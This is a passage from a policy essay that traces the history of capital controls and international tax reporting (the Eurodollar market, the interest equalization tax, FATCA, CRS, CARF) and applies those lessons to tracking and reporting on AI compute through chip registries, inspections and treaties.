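Multinational companies had an easier method because they were both buyer and seller. If a country stopped a subsidiary from sending $10 million to its parent, the parent could charge it $10 million more for parts. Both sides recorded the same price, so comparing customs records would not reveal the overcharge. Desai, Foley and Hines (2006), in *Capital Controls, Liberalizations, and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that American companies reported lower profits in countries with controls, by about as much as if the corporate tax rate had been 27% higher. Their subsidiaries there were also 9.8% more likely to pay dividends to the parent, apparently to get money out while they could. The controls therefore reduced the host country's tax revenue, and some money still left.

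The Eurodollar market, which grew up in London in the late 1950s, let companies avoid the rules openly. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit in a bank outside the United States and is unrelated to the euro. If an Italian exporter deposited $1 million in London, the London bank would normally hold matching dollars in a New York account. The dollars in effect stayed in the United States, but American rules did not apply to the exporter's deposit. One such rule, Regulation Q, capped the interest that banks in the United States could pay. London banks could pay more and lend the dollars to anyone who wanted them.

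Britain allowed this while keeping strict controls on pounds. It wanted to restore London as a financial centre, and foreigners' dollars did not threaten its own reserves. Obstfeld notes that the United States encouraged the market too, because it made dollars more attractive to hold and gave American banks a way to serve their customers abroad. But the market later helped speculators bet against the dollar.

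### The interest equalization tax of 1963

In the early 1960s, foreign governments and companies were borrowing heavily in New York, where interest rates were lower than in Europe. Each loan sent dollars abroad while the US government was worried about its balance of payments. President Kennedy responded in July 1963 by proposing a tax on Americans who bought foreign shares and bonds. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964), the aim was to bring the cost of borrowing in New York closer to the cost in other industrial countries. Congress passed the tax more than a year later but backdated it to the day after Kennedy's announcement, so that investors couldn't avoid it by buying before it became law.

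The rate rose with the length of the loan, to 15% on the longest bonds. Take a 28.5-year bond with a face value of $100, and an American investor who wants a 5% return. With the tax, the investor pays $115 but still gets only $100 back at the end. The bond has to pay enough interest to cover both the return on the extra $15 and its loss:

5% × $115 + $0.25 a year to recover the $15 ≈ $6.00

The borrower therefore has to offer 6% instead of 5%. Americans owed the tax, but foreign borrowers bore most of it, because investors in New York would not otherwise have bought their bonds.

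A difference of one percentage point was enough to move bond business from Wall Street to Europe. In early 1964, before the tax became law, Time reported that sales of dollar bonds in Europe had risen from $10 million in the year before the tax was proposed to nearly $100 million in the six months after. Wall Street had just lost a $15 million bond issue by the city of Oslo to London. Britain helped by cutting its tax on transfers of securities in August 1963 and by again allowing bearer bonds, which belong to whoever holds the paper.

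Eurobonds are bonds sold outside the country whose currency they use. *Euro-Bonds*, a 1968 article by Barrett for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that borrowers sold about $700 million of them in 1964 and almost $1.9 billion in 1967. In the first half of 1968 they sold $1.7 billion, of which affiliates of American companies sold about $1.3 billion. By then the US government was limiting how much money these companies could send out of the country to invest, so they raised the money abroad instead.

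The tax partly worked. Borrowers from the countries it covered largely stopped selling bonds in New York, and Americans bought few Eurobonds because they would have owed the tax on those too. Most of the money for Eurobonds came from Europeans and from foreigners with Swiss bank accounts. But Barrett points out that a foreigner could sell American shares to an American and spend the proceeds on Eurobonds, so some American money still left. Borrowers could also take loans from American banks, because the tax did not cover bank loans until 1965.

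London might have taken some of this business even without the tax. British officials began exploring the idea in October 1962, and Belgium sold dollar bonds there in May 1963, two months before Kennedy announced the tax. The tax probably turned a small new market into a large one much faster. It moved the place of business more than the profits, since New York firms soon overtook London firms as the leading organisers of Eurobond sales. In a May 1974 speech in the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, a commissioner of the US securities regulator complained that the country's markets had become "in effect, a domestic securities market". The tax had ended that January, but London, which by then had the banks, staff and customers, remained the centre of the Eurobond market.

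### The removals of 1974, 1979 and 1988

The fixed exchange rates collapsed first. Speculators sold dollars faster than governments could buy them, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. This removed the main reason for controls, because a country whose currency can rise and fall can let money move freely and still set its own interest rate. Japan and several European governments nevertheless proposed a joint system of controls that year. The United States refused, and abolished its own controls in January 1974.

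Britain followed in October 1979, lifting the controls it had introduced as a wartime measure 40 years earlier. Margaret Thatcher's new government favoured free markets, and North Sea oil was pushing up the pound, so money leaving the country was less of a worry than usual.

France took longer. In 1983 its Socialist government still required travellers to carry a booklet, the *carnet de change*, that recorded their purchases of foreign currency. France began to relax its controls at the end of that year and removed the last of them in January 1990. By then the *Council Directive of 24 June 1988 for the implementation of Article 67* (1988) had already required European Community members to abolish restrictions on capital movements between their residents by 1 July 1990, with more time for Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland. A government could bring back controls on short-term money in an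 emergency, but for no more than six months. Free movement of capital, including to and from countries outside Europe, later became part of the European treaties.

The directive ended restrictions on capital movements, but governments could still require people to declare them for tax or statistics, as long as this did not impede the movements themselves. It also gave the Commission until the end of 1988 to propose measures against tax evasion, and the Council until June 1989 to take a position on them. But tax measures needed every member's agreement, and the Council did not adopt a law on taxing savings held in other member states until 2003, 13 years after savers became free to move their money.

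### Why governments gave up

Political scientists disagree about whether governments had a choice about giving up capital controls. In *The Obsolescence of Capital Controls?* (1993), Goodman and Pauly compared Japan, Germany, France and Italy and argued that companies had made controls too costly to keep. As companies expanded abroad, they could evade the rules through their own subsidiaries or threaten to move their business to a country without controls. Governments risked losing investment if they tightened the rules, but if they did nothing, the rules mainly bound people without foreign subsidiaries.

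Helleiner, in *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance* (1994), replies that governments opened the way for the companies. Britain could have banned the Eurodollar market, and the United States could have accepted joint controls in 1973. But both wanted the business for their own financial centres, and once they opened up, other countries followed to avoid losing theirs. Helleiner also doubts that technology made controls impossible. In a 2008 lecture (in the Trudeau Foundation's *Eric Helleiner*), Helleiner points out that electronic payments leave a trace, unlike cash, and pass through a few central systems that governments can monitor.

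Abdelal gives Europeans the leading role in freeing capital movement. A country that drops its capital controls can bring them back unless a treaty or directive forbids it, and European officials wrote most of those rules. Three of the most important officials were French: Jacques Delors at the European Commission, Henri Chavranski at the OECD and Michel Camdessus at the IMF. France accepted free capital movement partly in exchange for German support for a common currency. At the OECD, a senior American official advised his own government to keep quiet and let the Europeans lead. By 2005 the European and OECD rules covered 70–80% of the world's capital flows.

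Abdelal's interviews also support part of Goodman and Pauly's argument. Chavranski recalled that French controls had failed because "those who were less well connected bore their burden most". The rich got their money out, while the middle class remained subject to the *carnet*. Evasion helps to explain why a Socialist government changed its mind about controls, but not why it then wanted rules that bound other countries.

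Helleiner's claim that cooperation could have saved the controls is harder to judge, because nobody tried it on a large scale. The Bretton Woods planners had expected the country receiving the money to help the country it came from, which would have made hidden accounts much harder to open. But a joint system would have needed every important financial centre, and small places such as the Cayman Islands were already building an industry on staying out. China and India are better evidence for Helleiner. Both opened to trade and grew quickly while keeping their controls, which shows that companies can make controls harder to maintain but can't by themselves force a large country to abolish them.

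### What later controls achieved

Several governments have used controls since the 1990s, usually with narrower aims than those of 1944. Chile wanted foreign money that would stay. From 1992 anyone bringing in certain kinds of foreign capital had to leave 30% of it with the central bank for a year without interest, however soon the rest left. Cooper (1999) lists this with similar devices, such as Switzerland's limits on interest paid to foreigners. If a lender could have earned 6% elsewhere, the extra cost was:

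cost per year = (30% × 6%) ÷ (70% × years the money stays)

That is about 10% a year for money that stays three months, 2.6% for one year and 0.5% for five. The economist Sebastian Edwards reports that short-term money fell from about 90% of recorded inflows in 1990 to less than 5% in 1997. Some of this fall was probably relabelling, because borrowers had an incentive to report short loans as long ones. A 2000 study by José De Gregorio, Edwards and Rodrigo Valdés found that the rule did lengthen the average loan, but had little lasting effect on the exchange rate or domestic interest rates. Chile cut the requirement to zero in 1998, when it needed foreign money again.

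On 1 September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Malaysia tried to stop money from leaving by barring foreign investors from taking out the proceeds of share sales for a year. It also ended trading of its currency abroad by requiring holders to bring their ringgit home within a month. The economists Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik compared Malaysia with South Korea and Thailand at the time each had turned to the IMF for help, and found that Malaysia recovered faster, with smaller losses of jobs and wages. Critics argue that the crisis was already easing across Asia by September 1998. South Korea's economy grew by about 11% in 1999 and Malaysia's by about 6%. The Cato Institute, which opposes capital controls, calls Malaysia's success only apparent and notes that the government repealed the controls in May 2001.

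Iceland's controls lasted longer. Its three main banks failed in October 2008, when foreigners held Icelandic currency and bonds worth roughly 40% of the country's GDP. If they had all sold at once, the króna would have collapsed further. In November, with the IMF's support, the government blocked them from converting the money. Some exporters then found they could buy cheap krónur abroad and bring them home, so in 2009 parliament made exporters invoice in foreign currency. The controls also gave the government bargaining power. In 2015 it threatened the estates of the failed banks with a 39% tax, and they handed over a large part of their Icelandic assets in return for permission to pay their foreign creditors. Iceland lifted most of the controls in March 2017.

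China has the largest system of capital controls still in use. A resident can normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. This limit did not prevent a rush to move money abroad after the currency fell in 2015, and China's reserves dropped from almost $4 trillion in mid-2014 to about $3 trillion in January 2017. Repaying foreign debts accounted for part of the drop, but about $200 billion a year left through channels that the official statistics could not identify. The government then inspected foreign takeovers and large transfers more strictly, and the reserves stopped falling. A lot of money gets past the controls when people are frightened, but the controls gave the government time to respond that a country without them would not have had.

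The IMF has changed its position on capital controls in response to such cases. In 1997 its management wanted to amend its founding agreement to promote free capital movement, but the Asian crisis and opposition in the US Congress ended the plan. In 2012 it accepted that full liberalisation is not the right goal for every country at all times, and that controls can help during a sudden inflow if they don't replace other necessary policies. In 2022 it also accepted some controls on inflows before any surge, where borrowers are building up risky foreign-currency debt.

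Even a control that works may do more harm than good. Voth cites an estimate that capital controls, fixed exchange rates and limits on credit together added as much as 0.9% a year to economic growth between 1960 and 1995. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the controls from that of the other two policies, and Voth also cites evidence from Italy, France and Belgium that the controls made interest rates less stable.

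### Money and compute on five points

AI compute is easier to control than money on some points and harder on others.

| | Money | AI compute | Compared with money, compute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bulk | A transfer weighs nothing | 4,000 H100s weigh about 65 tonnes in their servers | Easier to control |
| Producers | Any bank can create a dollar deposit | A handful of firms make advanced chips | Easier |
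| Use at a distance | The owner has to transfer it to spend it | A customer abroad can use chips that never move | Harder |
| Loss of value with age | Can earn interest for decades | About four years at the frontier | Easier to restrict, harder to tax late |
| Rival hosts | Need a few offices and lenient rules | Need power, land and years of building | Easier for security, harder for tax |

**Physical bulk.** Larkfield's chips cost $136 million, which would weigh 1.4 tonnes in $100 bills. Its servers weigh almost 50 times as much and need a suitable building at the other end. But one server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van, so bulk does much more to stop a whole cluster being moved than to stop it being smuggled in pieces. The smuggling estimates for China show how much can get through that way.

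The biggest difference between capital and compute is probably the number of producers. When the United States taxed foreign borrowers in New York, they could borrow dollars from banks in London instead, and those dollars bought just as much. A company that can't get Nvidia's chips has no equally good substitute, since Huawei's are weaker and scarcer. A government can therefore start its records at a few factories, which was never possible with bank deposits.

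The advantage depends on the countries where those factories are, mainly Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and on how quickly China catches up. Money also has a few chokepoints, as Helleiner observed. Most large dollar payments eventually pass through American banks, and Malaysia was able to close the offshore market in its currency because foreign holders ultimately needed accounts in Malaysia. A foreign data centre similarly depends on the United States for its next order of chips.

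Renting chips remotely closely resembles the Eurodollar market, in which a London bank lent dollars under British rules while the dollars stayed in New York. A company in Shanghai can likewise train a model on chips that stay in Johor. In both cases, officials watching the border see nothing. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this gap, but it has the same weakness as the old distinction between trade and capital. Regulators want to allow a Chinese company's online shop and question its AI training, so the company has a reason to describe the training as part of the shop. Larkfield can at least switch Osier off, whereas a lender can't take back money that the borrower has already spent.

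Model weights have no real equivalent in finance, because a developer can send a copy abroad and keep the original. A central bank can at least see its reserves fall when someone sends $1 million abroad, but copying weights abroad doesn't reduce any total that a government could monitor.

AI chips lose value as they age, so they can't be hidden for as long as money can. A family that hid money in Switzerland in 1960 could leave it there for its grandchildren, but someone who buys smuggled chips has to replace them every few years, and each purchase is another chance to get caught. New rules also take effect quickly, even if they cover only new chips, because at the recent rate of growth, today's chips will make up only about 15% of the world's compute in two years. The drawback is that governments are often too slow to collect tax while the chips are still worth something. A tax office that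 finds a hidden bank account after ten years can still take its share of the money, but a ten-year-old chip is nearly worthless, so the office can collect only if the owner has other assets.

Britain attracted the Eurodollar business by leaving it unregulated. A country that wants data centres must also supply land and a grid connection, and owners can't leave as easily once they have built. A sudden move abroad like the one to London in 1963 is therefore less likely. But governments still compete for the next data centre, and a state that hosts foreign-owned chips has little reason to ask who is renting them unless another government insists.

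In 1973 the United States refused joint controls on capital, which left other countries with little chance of making them work. Today its companies design most of the chips, and it is pressing other governments to enforce its export rules on them, so a tracking system has the support that capital controls lacked. But a government that taxes American-owned compute risks US retaliation, including limits on the chips it can buy.

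## Sharing reports between governments: from bank accounts to compute

After capital controls ended, people could legally keep money abroad, but most still owed tax at home on what it earned. For years, tax offices relied largely on them to declare those earnings. Governments then reduced evasion by making foreign banks report the accounts, while still letting money leave.

### Requests about one person at a time

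Until the 2010s, a tax office that suspected someone of hiding money abroad usually had to ask the other country about that person by name. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) explains that France could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders and needed a well-documented suspicion about each one. The United States made only 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010, under more than 80 treaties. A single Swiss bank had admitted that more than 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts.

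In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties allowing these requests. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. To measure the effect, Johannesen and Zucman used confidential quarterly figures on who held bank deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French residents' Swiss deposits by about 11%. But most of the money stayed offshore. French deposits rose in havens without a French treaty, and two years after the crackdown began, the havens' total deposits were the same as before.

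The 11% is a rough guide to evaders' behaviour because the figures also include companies that had ordinary reasons to hold money abroad. The shift between havens is easy to explain, because each haven needed to sign only 12 treaties, and almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. Linking every haven to every country would have taken about 11,000 treaties, so Johannesen and Zucman favoured a single agreement that all the havens joined at once.

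### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The United States had already required foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts every year, without waiting for a request, under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. If a bank refuses, payers must withhold 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, including interest and dividends, for the US tax authority. Few international banks could do without American investments, so almost all agreed to report. Where local secrecy laws prevented banks from reporting directly, many governments collected the data from them and forwarded it to the United States. The first reports arrived in 2015.

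Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange in September 2013, and a year later the OECD produced the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Under the CRS, a bank works out where each foreign customer is resident for tax and reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax office. That office sends the data to the customer's home country once a year. The first exchanges took place in 2017.

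The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) reports that 127 countries and territories have started exchanging data or promised to. They all use one shared transmission system, and each must pass a data security check before receiving any data. In 2025, China and the United Arab Emirates each sent data to 81 partners.

### How much hidden money came into view

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where the tax authority gave researchers the roughly 650,000 reports it receives from foreign banks each year. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched these reports with Danes' tax returns, wealth records and international bank transfers. The researchers compared the money people moved home from their own foreign accounts with the payments they received from other people abroad, before and after the new reporting system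 began. They also audited a random sample of taxpayers whose returns disagreed with the banks' reports.

Of every $100 that would otherwise have stayed hidden, Danes moved about $40 home and began declaring another $20. A further $10 remained undeclared, but the tax office could now see it. The other $30 stayed hidden. Most of the money moved home belonged to the richest 0.1% of households.

In *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, extended the early Danish results to the world. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, assume that banks fail to report 30% of offshore household wealth. In the central scenario, owners evade tax on 90% of that part and pay in full on the rest:

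30% × 90% = 27% of offshore wealth untaxed

Before governments began automatically exchanging bank account reports, at least 90% of offshore wealth went undeclared. Evasion has since fallen by a factor of about three. The untaxed share is 15% if owners evade tax on only half the unreported wealth, and 37% if they evade tax on all of it and on a tenth of the reported wealth.

The 30% figure is Danish, so it doesn't independently confirm the Danish study. Other countries may do worse. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, by Boas, Collin and colleagues, compared reported wealth with estimates of offshore wealth and found that the CRS covered 38% to 93% of the estimated total, depending on the country. But the paper also cites newer studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that found large improvements.

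*Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that the wealth households hold abroad stayed at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. Governments that share reports can therefore tax much more of this wealth while leaving people free to hold it where they like, which capital controls did not allow.

### Gaps in the bank reports

Some of the remaining evasion involves assets that banks don't hold. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, reports that roughly 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or about $45 billion, went into British property, which the CRS does not cover. By January 2026, 26 countries had committed to exchanging property data, but only data that is "readily available".

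Companies are another weak point. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax offices could match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain matched 60% of the accounts of companies that merely hold investments. The CRS also lets "active" businesses, those that earn most of their income from trading, keep their owners' names out of the report, and the customer first declares whether it is active.

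A bank can also pass its reporting duty to someone else. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man. According to Parrinello, funds, trust companies and wealth managers were responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there. Some of these entities belonged to the clients they were supposed to report.

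The largest gap is the United States, which never joined the CRS. It receives data under FATCA but sends back much less, and its banks don't have to report who ultimately owns a company's account. Godar and Vergara estimate that 44% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth is in the United States. Many poor countries can't receive data because they must first be able to send it, and they can't afford the systems. As a result, 37% of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa falls outside any automatic exchange.

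Host countries have little reason to fix these problems. Singapore gains no revenue by checking that its banks report Danes' accounts correctly, and Denmark can't audit a bank in Singapore. Boas and colleagues note that an OECD review found that 36% of 101 jurisdictions fell partly or wholly short of the standard.

### The crypto-asset framework

Crypto-assets such as bitcoin fell outside the CRS because their owners can hold them without a bank. In 2023 the OECD published the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), which requires exchanges, brokers and trading platforms to establish where each customer is resident for tax and report the year's transactions. If the customer is a company, they must also identify the people who control it.

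About 76 countries have committed to the framework, but none was due to exchange data before 2027. In June 2025, the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) listed 52 that would start in 2027, including Switzerland, which has since postponed its start to 2028. The Swiss government approved 57 partners on 25 November 2026 (Faridi, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*, 2026). Hong Kong passed its law three weeks earlier, and its providers will collect data from January 2027 for exchange in 2028 (蕃新聞, *香港立法會通過CARF加密資產稅務申報法案*, 2026). Australia was still consulting on a draft law in October (Australian Treasury, *Crypto asset tax transparency*, 2026). The United States is aiming for 2029, according to FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss*.

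The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) is a closer model for compute than the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), because it relies on reports from the companies that serve customers. It misses people who keep crypto-assets on their own devices and never use a provider, just as a similar system for compute would miss a company that trains models on its own chips.

### An international compute report

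No government exchanges such reports on AI compute. Suppose that Norway, where Larkfield's 4,000 chips are, wanted to start.

The company that runs the cluster is the natural one to report, as a bank does for accounts, since it knows both the chips and the customers. Larkfield's subsidiary would be reporting on itself, as the Isle of Man trust companies did. Norway could compare the subsidiary's return with one from the data centre's landlord, who knows how much power the chips draw, and with Nvidia's sales records. All these records exist, but no law requires anyone to bring them together.

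**Identifiers.** Every chip has a serial number, but no international register lists them. Companies have tax numbers, and many have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use worldwide. Neither shows who ultimately owns the company. That gap matters more for compute than for bank accounts, because companies own nearly all large clusters. A reporting system for compute would also have to drop the CRS exemption for active businesses. Osier earns its income by selling tokens, so it would count as an active business under the CRS definition, and its owners would not be reported.

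**Data fields and recipients.** The table shows what Norway might collect and where it might send each item.

| Item | Entry | Who could confirm it | Norway sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Subsidiary in country D, parent Larkfield | Company registers | United States, D |
| Capacity | 4,000 H100s, 63 million TPP | Nvidia | United States, D |
| Rental income | $70 million | Larkfield's accounts | United States, D |
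| Large customers | Osier, 35 million chip-hours, $70 million | Osier's tax return | Brazil |
| Serial numbers and address | Full list | An inspector | Nobody, unless there is an inspection |

Tax reporting rules give each tax office the information it needs about its own taxpayers, but security officials would need different rules. If the Malaysian company Kelana reported under the tax rules that it rents compute to the Shanghai developer Lanting, Malaysia would send the data to China but not to the United States, which wants it most. A security agreement would also have to send the data to the country that supplied the chips.

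Timing is also a problem. Countries normally exchange each year's bank data by the end of the following September, nine months after the year ends. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI compute would roughly double in those nine months, so quarterly reports would be more useful.

The system that transmits Common Reporting Standard (CRS) data could probably carry reports on compute, and the tax convention behind the CRS already supports the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. But the convention protects the data governments collect for tax and limits its use for other purposes. Tax offices could therefore start with existing law, while export-control officials would probably need a new treaty.

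FATCA worked because refusing to take part was expensive. The equivalent for compute would be to withhold advanced chips from countries that don't report. The United States has the licensing power to do this and has warned countries that tolerate evasion, but it has not made reporting a condition of chip access for whole countries. A chip ban would also act more slowly than FATCA's 30% withholding tax, which takes effect with the next interest payment, because a ban affects a data centre only when it needs new chips.

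A rival could learn a lot from the size of a developer's cluster and the date it was switched on. To protect this information, Norway could send totals in broad bands and withhold the details. Larkfield could also file a digital fingerprint of its chip list, so that any later change would be detectable, and show an inspector only the entries the inspector picked. This method is standard in cryptography, but nobody uses it for chip registers. Tax offices already face data security checks, and these have consequences. For example, the OECD records that Curaçao suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its safeguards.

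A company-wide report would be easier to introduce. Large multinationals already tell tax offices each year how much income, tax and activity they have in each country, and the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) reviewed the rules in 142 jurisdictions. A government could add lines for AI chips owned and AI chips rented. A tax office could then see that a group had, say, 60% of its chips in a country where it declared 2% of its profit. The report would contain no information about customers, and smaller owners such as Larkfield would fall below the €750 million revenue threshold.

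Any of these systems would take time. FATCA took five years from law to first data, and the CRS and CARF each took about four years from endorsement or publication to first exchanges. If governments agreed on a compute report in 2027, the first data might arrive in 2031, too late for most of today's chips.

### Registries, inspections and treaties

Proposals from AI researchers mostly aim at safety and go further than a tax report. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested making their chip registry international, so that a chip would keep its entry when it crossed a border. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would also check a sample of chips for evidence of forbidden training runs. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful systems, and suggested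 tracking compute and energy use.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in the same year that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods made with those countries' AI. This proposal comes closest to FATCA, because a country that stayed out would lose trade.

Scher's threshold of 16 H100s comes from a draft treaty written with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Owners would have to move any larger cluster to a monitored site. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Larkfield's run would be 12 times that limit. No government has adopted any of these plans.

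An agreement on compute would need far fewer members than one on bank accounts. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together host about 82% of the computing power added since 2022. But the two countries are unlikely to trust each other with the data. An honest Chinese report would list smuggled chips, and American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. China could report totals without serial numbers, but inspectors would then struggle to check the totals.

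China's participation in the CRS shows that it will exchange sensitive data when it gets something in return. Such exchanges can also break down. The OECD has no data on Russian exchanges since 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

The United States and its allies could begin sharing reports on compute without China. Johannesen and Zucman's results suggest that customers would then move to countries outside the agreement, but those countries would have trouble expanding their data centres if the members included every maker of leading chips. A greater danger is that the United States would collect reports from others and send back little, as it did with bank data. Other governments would then learn little, because the United States hosts most of the new computing power.

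States that earn money from hosting data centres would have little incentive to check what is reported, as Singapore does with accounts held by Danes, so they might sign an agreement and then check nothing. Outside inspectors could count chips at randomly chosen sites, and host states could receive something in return, such as reports on what their own companies rent abroad, but hosts would still be tempted to overlook a good customer.

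Armed forces will not let foreigners study their computers, so an exemption for military sites is probably unavoidable. But a government could then move a forbidden training run to an army base. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Inspectors could similarly count chips at military sites without seeing what they run, which would partly address the problem. But the count would reveal the size of a military cluster, which some governments would also refuse to disclose.

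Customer reports could also help a repressive government identify critics who rent computing power abroad. The risk depends largely on the reporting threshold. At 12 million TPP, a customer would be spending about $13 million a year at Larkfield's prices, which few newspapers or exile groups could afford. At 16 H100s, a customer would be spending about $280,000 a year, and the reports would include university laboratories and small companies. A high threshold and the right to stop sending data to a government that misuses it would limit the harm, but that government would still have the names it had already received.
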